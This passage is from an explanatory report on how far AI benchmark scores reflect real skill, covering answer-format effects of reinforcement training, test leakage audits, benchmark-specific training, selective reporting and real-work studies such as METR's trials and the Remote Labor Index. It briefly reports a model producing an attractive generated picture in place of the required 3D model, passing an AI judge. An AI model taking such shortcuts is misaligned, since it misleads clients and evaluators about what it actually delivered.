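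Some of the logic-grid gain that Cheng and colleagues measured may instead have come from the model learning to format its answers as the grader requires. A base model that never does this will fail however many attempts it gets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on code alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.3% to 31.2% on a similar puzzle test, while the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% with no extra training. The code training may have taught the model the required answer format.

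New and existing skills are also harder to separate on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at single steps it can already do, which makes longer solutions possible. As in the earlier example of a 20-step task, a small gain on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. A model could therefore begin to solve problems that were practically out of reach without learning any new kind of step.

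In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) groups models by what they can do before RLVR. If a model sometimes finds complete solutions, RLVR can make them more frequent. If it can do each step but almost never combines them, it needs to learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs to learn those first. Qu has examined this scheme only on artificial tasks with three small language models. It could still explain why some studies find new skills and others don't, since the same training would have different effects on models with different initial abilities.

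Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model was likely to produce but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that appeared during training and presented them as reasoning behavior built from scratch. One activates on a standard phrase for stating the final answer, and another on the words "we can write". Features like these could be part of better reasoning or just of a new writing style.

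*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that even when a behavior looks new, outsiders usually can't tell whether the original model lacked it, showed it very rarely or had seen it in pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem with artificial tasks for which they know all the training data, but then they learn less about real models.

### Learned answer habits

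A model can also gain points by learning to put its answers where the grading program reads them, even if the training isn't aimed at a particular test. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Mathematics training usually rewards a model for using a formatting command that puts a box around its final answer. Asked about a runner's average speed, one original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version gave the same answer in a box. A grading program that reads only boxed answers marked the first response wrong and the second right.

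Lyu scored the same responses twice, first with grading programs copied from public code and then with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either format. Across four pairs of original and trained models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the second program, so 82% of the gain measured by the public programs came from answer format. When other language models replaced the second program and graded a sample of the responses, the share was 77%.

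For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different method, format accounted for only 2% of the gain (confidence interval −19% to 20%). The larger original model already put its answers in a box when asked. Format also made almost no difference on the mathematics tests, where the smaller original models already used boxes. Lyu generated all the responses for this study and didn't re-score any published results, so the 82% doesn't measure how much of any published gain is real.

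Answer habits may explain some of the stranger results in the other experiments. Yang, Wang and colleagues' model started at about 10% on GPQA and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training, below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions, and Yin and colleagues measured 43.4% for the same original model on GPQA-Diamond.

The same habit might explain part of the effect of training order. All the science training problems were multiple-choice, so later practice on mathematics could have weakened the habit of answering with a letter. But later practice on logic or puzzles hardly lowered the science score, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

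The programming scores that Yin and colleagues reported also changed too abruptly to reflect skill alone. In a run that stopped after one pass through the mathematics problems, the HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3%. After five passes it was 81.1%. The researchers attribute the early scores mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that often wrote the code for a line break instead of starting a new line. Correcting this before grading raised the original model's MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1%.

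Their mathematics gains are harder to attribute to better formatting. A check of wrong answers on MATH-500 found that only 1.8% of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the original model's responses to about 20% in four trained models. These errors included responses that got stuck repeating themselves, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish. The check didn't cover programming.

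After logic training, the model's score on logic problems rose from 21% to 98%. Habits can't explain this rise either, since a model must work out the right answers to score that high. Its score on other puzzles rose by only 3 points, so it may have learned a method that works only for puzzles about knights and knaves.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 8 billion. Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models, and the training runs were short, often on a few thousand problems. Many comparisons rest on a single run of each kind. When Yin and colleagues repeated one run, most scores changed by 2 points or less, but the GPQA score changed by 4.

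Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Answer format accounted for 82% of the gain in Lyu's 7-billion-parameter models and about 2% in the 32-billion-parameter pair. A leading model has already learned to format its answers, so it should gain less from that than the small base models did. It may also be able to combine its skills in ways that small models can't, in which case the gains from practice in one domain could spread further.

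The evidence from leading models is less direct. Kaplan's statement that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores suggests that such training can improve results on many benchmarks at once. But it doesn't show how much practice in one domain improved results in another, and the index draws heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have used this training most. A developer could measure the spread directly by training two copies of a leading model, giving only one of them practice in a chosen domain but otherwise training them the same way, and comparing their scores in that domain.

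## Audits of scores raised by test leakage and test-specific training

Unlike the researchers who ran the training experiments, people who read a released model's scores usually don't know what the model was taught. They can't tell directly whether a higher score came from greater skill, from practice on that type of test, or from training on the test's answers, so auditors look for indirect signs.

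| Cause of a higher score | What the model learned from | Sign | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Material not aimed at the test | The score holds up on new questions | The new questions may also resemble practice material |
| Test-specific training | Similar questions, or the test's format | The score falls when the questions change | The changed questions may be harder |
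| Test leakage | The test's own questions or answers | The model writes out test questions that nobody gave it | A model can learn from a question without being able to write it out |

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes test-specific training from leakage and says it is not malpractice. The paper argues that such training still makes comparisons unfair, because one model may have had far more practice than another.

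Test-specific training can also produce real skill. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose training data to match a benchmark. The researchers convert benchmark examples and a sample of web documents into lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar they are. They score each sampled document by its similarity to the benchmark and train a classifier to predict that score for the rest of the collection. They then keep the documents that rank highest. A model trained on these documents may learn useful facts and methods as well as the style of the test. Separating the two would require testing the same knowledge in a different form.

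### Base models that write out the test

Leakage is easier to identify, but the older methods of detecting it give ambiguous results. A model may predict a test's text unusually well because it has seen the text or because the text is predictable. Similarly, a model that completes a question from its first half may have memorized the question or inferred the rest.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used a stricter method on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as is usual for base models, but let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a series of programming problems in their original order, including the misspelling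 "examble".

A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with any answer options or accompanying passage and the reference answer. The reproduced text could differ in spacing and capital letters, but paraphrases did not count. The table gives the share of each test that leaked.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
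| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained large parts of several tests. It doesn't show that Baidu included them on purpose, since a developer can accidentally collect copies of public tests from the internet. A result of 0% doesn't prove that the test was absent from a model's training data.

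Leading commercial models have also seen test material. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Qin and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules found only in hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1.

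### Why the adjusted scores overcorrect

To estimate how much the leaked questions had contributed, Qin and colleagues recalculated each score with those questions marked wrong.

| Model | Original average | Adjusted average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

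ERNIE fell from first place to last. Even the two small losses are somewhat overstated, because about a third of each comes from WinoGrande. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but the matches still lower the adjusted averages.

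The larger problem is that the adjusted score counts every memorized question as one the model could not solve. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%. The other three models originally scored between 76% and 99%. A model that had never seen HumanEval but was otherwise as good as ERNIE would surely solve more than 4% of such short problems.

A fairer estimate of ERNIE's accuracy uses only the questions it did not reproduce, and can be calculated from the published figures. On GPQA-Main, for example, ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 questions and answered 147 of the other 293 correctly, or 50%.

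| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Remaining questions only | Best original score among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91% | 17% | 86–87% | 85% |
| GPQA-Main | 59% | 33% | 50% | 51% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 14% | 97% | 96% |

By this estimate, leakage added about 5 points on GSM8K, 9 on GPQA-Main and 1 on OpenBookQA, so the adjusted scores are 74, 26 and 84.

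The estimate could be too low if ERNIE had also seen many of the remaining questions, or too high if the leaked questions were easier than the rest. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models reproduced none of this test, so their results on the same two groups of questions would show whether the leaked ones were easier.

The adjustment can also miss leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the exact HumanEval+ reference code for only 6.1%. It therefore kept almost all its credit on HumanEval+ while losing almost all of it on HumanEval. When Qin and colleagues counted every reproduced question as leaked, with or without its answer, ERNIE's average fell further, to 60.9.

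ERNIE also leads on the seven of 20 benchmarks where all four models had leakage rates below 1%, which left almost nothing to correct. It averages 83.9 on those seven, ahead of Hy3-preview (82.0), MiMo-V2.5 (80.1) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (77.6). Its lead there is about 2 points, compared with 5 on the full set. Leakage probably explains part of ERNIE's lead on the full set, but its last place is a result of the scoring rule.

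### Coding tasks with changed requirements

Test-specific training leaves no copied text to find, so auditors change the questions instead. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the software projects involved, which limits leakage.

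Qin and colleagues ran two models on the original and changed versions of 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted, learning the familiar tasks too specifically.

But the changed tasks may just be harder. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and unusual requirements may be harder than usual ones even for a programmer who has seen neither version. As a rough check, in the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, DeepSeek's drop corresponds to a rise in difficulty of about 0.63. The same rise would take Kimi from 83.8% to about 73%, 5 points above its actual score. Qin and colleagues ran each changed task only twice, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The two drops are therefore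 about what we would expect if the changes had made the tasks harder for every model.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how much difficulty alone can affect scores. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, deliberately made this version of its benchmark harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Every model in its comparison scored lower on the new version.

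| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The drops differ so much that a uniform increase in difficulty can't easily explain them all. SWE-2 went from third place to last. Its developer may have trained it on tasks like those in the old version, or the model may be worse at large code changes, which the old version tested less.

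A model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out could serve as a control for MaxxBench. It can't have been trained for DeepSWE, so its drop in score would measure the added difficulty. If its score also fell by 13 points, overfitting would explain little of the drop. Programmers who had seen neither version could also serve as a control, if each person attempted only one version of a task.

Planning the control in advance would be better still. Benchmark makers could write two versions of each task, publish one chosen at random, and keep the other private. The random choice should make the two sets about equally hard, so a model that later did much better on the public set would probably have benefited from leakage or practice.

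An older study of school mathematics came closer to this design by using GSM1k, a new set of problems written to mirror GSM8K. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, report that models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K. New problems written to match the old ones are better evidence than changed requirements, as long as the two sets are close in difficulty.

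### Giving every model the same preparation

If some models have had more training for a test than others, another remedy is to train them all for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed fine-tuning every model, or training it further, on the same relatively small set of task-relevant examples before comparing them. This approach is now known as train-before-test.

The results are relevant to the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Before the adjustment, high accuracy on MMLU seemed to emerge only in larger models. According to a summary of the work by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, after the adjustment accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes, and old and new models followed the same trend. Some of the apparent progress between generations had therefore come from better preparation for the test.

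Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the approach on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, then tested that copy on the same benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

To measure how far two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models, they used Kendall's τ (tau):

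τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that two models are as likely to be in opposite orders as in the same order. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the training. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component, which earlier sections used as a sign of a general factor, explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%.

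The fine-tuning itself may have made the models alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Among base models, the ranking by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78), so the fine-tuned scores reflect something already present in the base models. The agreement was weaker for models tuned to follow instructions (0.51).

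Unequal practice may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. If small models were close to guessing on some tests before the training, their ranking on those tests was partly random. Training that lifted them above chance would make the rankings agree better even if no developer had prepared for any test. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as over a fifth of the models failing to improve. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models, many of which outsiders can't fine-tune freely.

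The method also differs from an ordinary benchmark because it measures performance after fine-tuning. Suppose developer A has taught its model tax law and developer B hasn't. Fine-tuning both on tax questions may make their scores similar, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model for its own work. But the similar scores would mislead someone who wants tax advice today, because A's model is better at that without further training. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe what they measure as a model's potential and recommend using ordinary tests alongside it.

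### A version that uses reinforcement learning

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can change a model's score substantially. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

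Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the training rewards the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

After this preparation, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original in published results. The gap almost disappeared once every model received the same preparation, although versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

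On MATH-500, a small Llama model had a published score of 0.6%, and a version of it trained for reasoning had 50.0%. After the preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Most of the 49-point gap had come from the original model's failure to use abilities it already had or could acquire with very little practice.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the gains are easy to reproduce. The preparation they used is reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training whose effect they wanted to remove. If one model catches up with another after this preparation, both may have learned to reason better from their training. The before-and-after comparison also mixes test conditions, because the earlier scores came from other researchers' papers. The change in conditions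 may explain why the trained Llama model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

Practicing on the test questions could also inflate the new scores. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practice on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the particular questions. Rewarding the most common answer can also teach a model to give the same answer to nearly every question. When the researchers skipped the first stage on a set of clinical cases, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The method is also poorly suited to programming, where correct solutions can differ from one another.

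The clinical cases also show that a model can score below its ability when a test is unfamiliar. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86% after the preparation, which gave it only one correct diagnosis to learn from.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can raise a published score without leakage or extra training by testing many models and reporting the best result. Cruz and Aji cite a 2025 investigation of the voting website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The investigation found that developers had tested up to 27 private variants before making one public.

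Selecting a good variant is a normal part of development, but it also selects for luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated variant will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. That is nearly as large as the 22-point spread between the top models of four leading companies on Arena in March 2026. Rating the chosen variant on a new set of votes would remove this advantage.

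Cruz and Aji still described selective disclosure as a problem in 2026, and by then developers had more to select from. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a September commentary on coding agents, Marie (2026) complained that developers publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling. A developer can raise its score by trying several setups and reporting only the best, just as it can by trying several models.

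How a leaderboard combines test scores affects how easily a developer can reach the top. Suppose a leading model scores 70% on each of ten tests and a rival scores 60%. If the rival's developer trains it on the questions from three tests and it scores 100% on those, its average rises to 72%, which puts it first on a leaderboard that ranks by average score. It still loses on the other seven tests, so a leaderboard that counted wins would keep it in second place.

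Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for real leaderboards in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*. On one with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the typical model would need training on 13 tasks to come first by average score. It would need training on 22 if the leaderboard instead ranked models by the average share of rivals they beat on each task. The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model first on it and changes no other score, but the experiments in the previous section showed that real training can affect other tasks too.

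Cruz and Aji propose an occasional sealed exam to deal with leakage, practice and selection. Developers would submit a fixed model before anyone outside a small committee knew the tasks or even their types. The organizers would run every model in the same harness, then publish the tasks, code and results. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks that permanent coding leaderboards include a public record of audits and leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

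A sealed exam can be used only once, because later models may train on its tasks after they are published. Each new exam would need new tasks, which might differ in difficulty, so a higher score than the year before would not by itself be evidence of progress. The organizers could solve this by running some of the previous year's models on the new exam.

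## Whether score gains appear in real work

Even a benchmark whose questions were kept secret would differ from real work. Benchmark makers need tasks that are cheap to run many times, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and much paid work has none of these features. A client may not know what they want until they see a draft, and it may take months to find out whether the work was any good. METR adds that developers can turn anything a program can grade into training tasks. A test graded this way will therefore overstate real performance unless it is more realistic than the tasks developers train on. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how directly rising benchmark scores turn into productivity once people have to fit AI into their existing work.

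### Developers working with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the best models at the time could fix 40 to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster.

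Those tools are now long out of date. A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
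| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the raw data don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

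A trial can miss all the time AI saves if developers leave a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out, the trial will show no saving.

The trial also had problems after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long they spent on a task, because they worked on something else while they waited.

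*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6%. The adjustment deliberately uses values that favor a large effect, so 20% is not a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The missing tasks and developers bias the measured speed-up downward, which supports that conclusion, but the trial provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

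Time saved also differs from value gained. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, and someone who finishes twice as many tasks doesn't produce twice as much value if the extra ones hardly matter. In a survey about AI use around March 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, but warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers accept

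Most coding benchmarks count a bug as fixed if the automated tests pass. In a real project, maintainers read a proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

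The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An adjusted rate of 100% therefore means doing as well as the human patches. On average, the five models passed the tests on 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged the models' patches on about 21% of the tasks, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. METR puts the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

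Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, problems a person might fix in minutes. METR also counted as accepted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The gap was similar, so minor flaws can't explain all of it.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. However, METR also helped them by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems, and doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what models can do. OpenAI used such a prompt when it ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, telling the model to follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated cleanup.

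Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

The human solutions in METR's sample were also small, changing about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The 24-point gap was measured on small fixes and may be quite different for larger changes.

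### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, extend the comparison beyond software. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals devised its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, such as making a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds.

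| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which of two unlabeled results is better, the model's or a professional's | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

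The grading of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differs less than their scores suggest. Epoch AI explains that GDPval's graders are experts in the field who see only the task and the two results. For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, counting ties as well as wins. GPT-5.2 Pro had led with 74% in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results on GDPval-AA instead, a version run by Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models on 220 tasks and turns the results into Elo ratings. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how often a model matches a professional. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis rated the top three models at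 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with an uncertainty of about 26 points, so they were effectively tied.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or about 38 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the 15.8% score to Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the figure first published, 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, five projects more than GPT-5.5, but that difference could easily be luck.

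Better test conditions explain part of the rise. The original runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. The latest ones allowed 24 hours per project, supplied over 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticized the first one's work. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default, because its tokens cost more. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the original models and scored only about 4%. Running an old model under the newest conditions would show how much those conditions matter.

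The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's average acceptance rate for four older models matched the human figure of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge can catch that only by opening the 3D file, and operating 3D software is among the things current agents do worst.

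### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

The greater length of projects in the Remote Labor Index does not seem to explain its low scores, since models did no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the Remote Labor Index and GDPval with a third test, APEX-Agents. The APEX-Agents tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about 2 hours, but the best score in February was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Its makers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models and had added irrelevant files alongside the useful ones.

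The type of output is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work that requires specialized software. This fits the modality experiments and the earlier lag in computer use. At the index's launch, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%. The successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

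In the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, GPT-5.5 could score 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index with the same ability if the tests' difficulties differed by about 4.4 units. Raising its ability by one unit would take the scores to about 94% and 15%. Each score would rise by about 9 points, but GDPval would look nearly solved, while progress on the Remote Labor Index would look rapid because the score had more than doubled.

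Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI can do, because both tests supply the necessary information at the start and involve no conversation with a client. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work such as tutoring and customer service, and GDPval covers only tasks done mainly on a computer. Brand and Burnham expect progress on both tests to reflect real usefulness, but mostly for isolated tasks. They think people would then spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

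### Four causes of a gap between scores and usefulness

A model may fail at work because it lacks information that a worker would have. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) uses email as an example. Models write good emails quickly, but to answer one about a project, a model may need to know what was said in a meeting and what the person it is writing for wants. Some task descriptions in SWE-bench similarly leave out details because, as OpenAI notes, people wrote them for each other, often as part of long discussions. An employer could test for missing context by giving the model the same files and conversations that the worker has. If the results improve, the model's skill wasn't the main obstacle.

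Unreliability is a different problem, since a model may have everything it needs and still fail now and then. Small failure rates add up over many steps, and they also force people to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, a model does it almost instantly and checking takes 15 minutes. If the model succeeds with probability p and the person redoes every failure, the expected time in minutes is:

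time = 15 + 60(1 − p)

Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to check a model's work on a task and an hour to redo it if it is wrong. The person then spends an average of 45 minutes per task if the model succeeds half the time, 21 minutes at 90% and just under 16 at 99%. The improvement from 90% to 99% saves only about 5 minutes because the person still checks everything. If an uncaught error takes 50 hours to fix, skipping the check saves time on average only when the model succeeds more than about 99.5% of the time. Above that rate, the person can stop spending 15 minutes checking each task. A model's usefulness can therefore change little over a wide range of scores and then improve suddenly.

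METR thinks some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating. It also warns that halving the number of times a person must step in may not halve the person's work, since the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. Few benchmarks are large or clean enough to confirm such a high success rate.

One weak skill can also hold up an entire job. Suppose an animated advertisement takes ten steps of an hour each. AI reduces nine of them to a minute, but a person must still match the animation to the voice-over, which takes an hour as before. Engineers calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

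speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. With f at 0.9 and s at 60, the whole job becomes 8.7 times faster. Even if the nine steps took no time, the whole job would become only 10 times faster.

| | Before AI | Nine steps nearly free | All ten nearly free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on separate tests of the ten skills | 0% | 90% | 100% |
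| Time per advertisement | 10 hours | 1 hour 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Advertisements finished without a person | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An AI that can do nine of the ten steps saves almost nine hours, but its score on a benchmark that counts only finished advertisements stays at zero until it can also do the tenth. The saving may also be smaller than the table suggests. If the person needs two hours to understand the AI's work before doing the last step, the job becomes only 3.2 times faster.

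Repeated attempts can help distinguish a weak skill from unreliability, because a model with one weak skill keeps failing at the same step, while an unreliable model fails at different steps. Evaluators could also have a person do only the step where the model keeps failing, then see whether a client would accept the result. For many projects in the Remote Labor Index, the first step to hand to a person would be operating the design software.

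Slow adoption can keep score gains from appearing in real work even when a model is good enough. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a company may still need to change its procedures, give agents access to its systems and decide who answers for mistakes. Low use can also be a sign that the tools aren't useful. Ho cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents never intentionally used AI at work, and 58% of those said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs.

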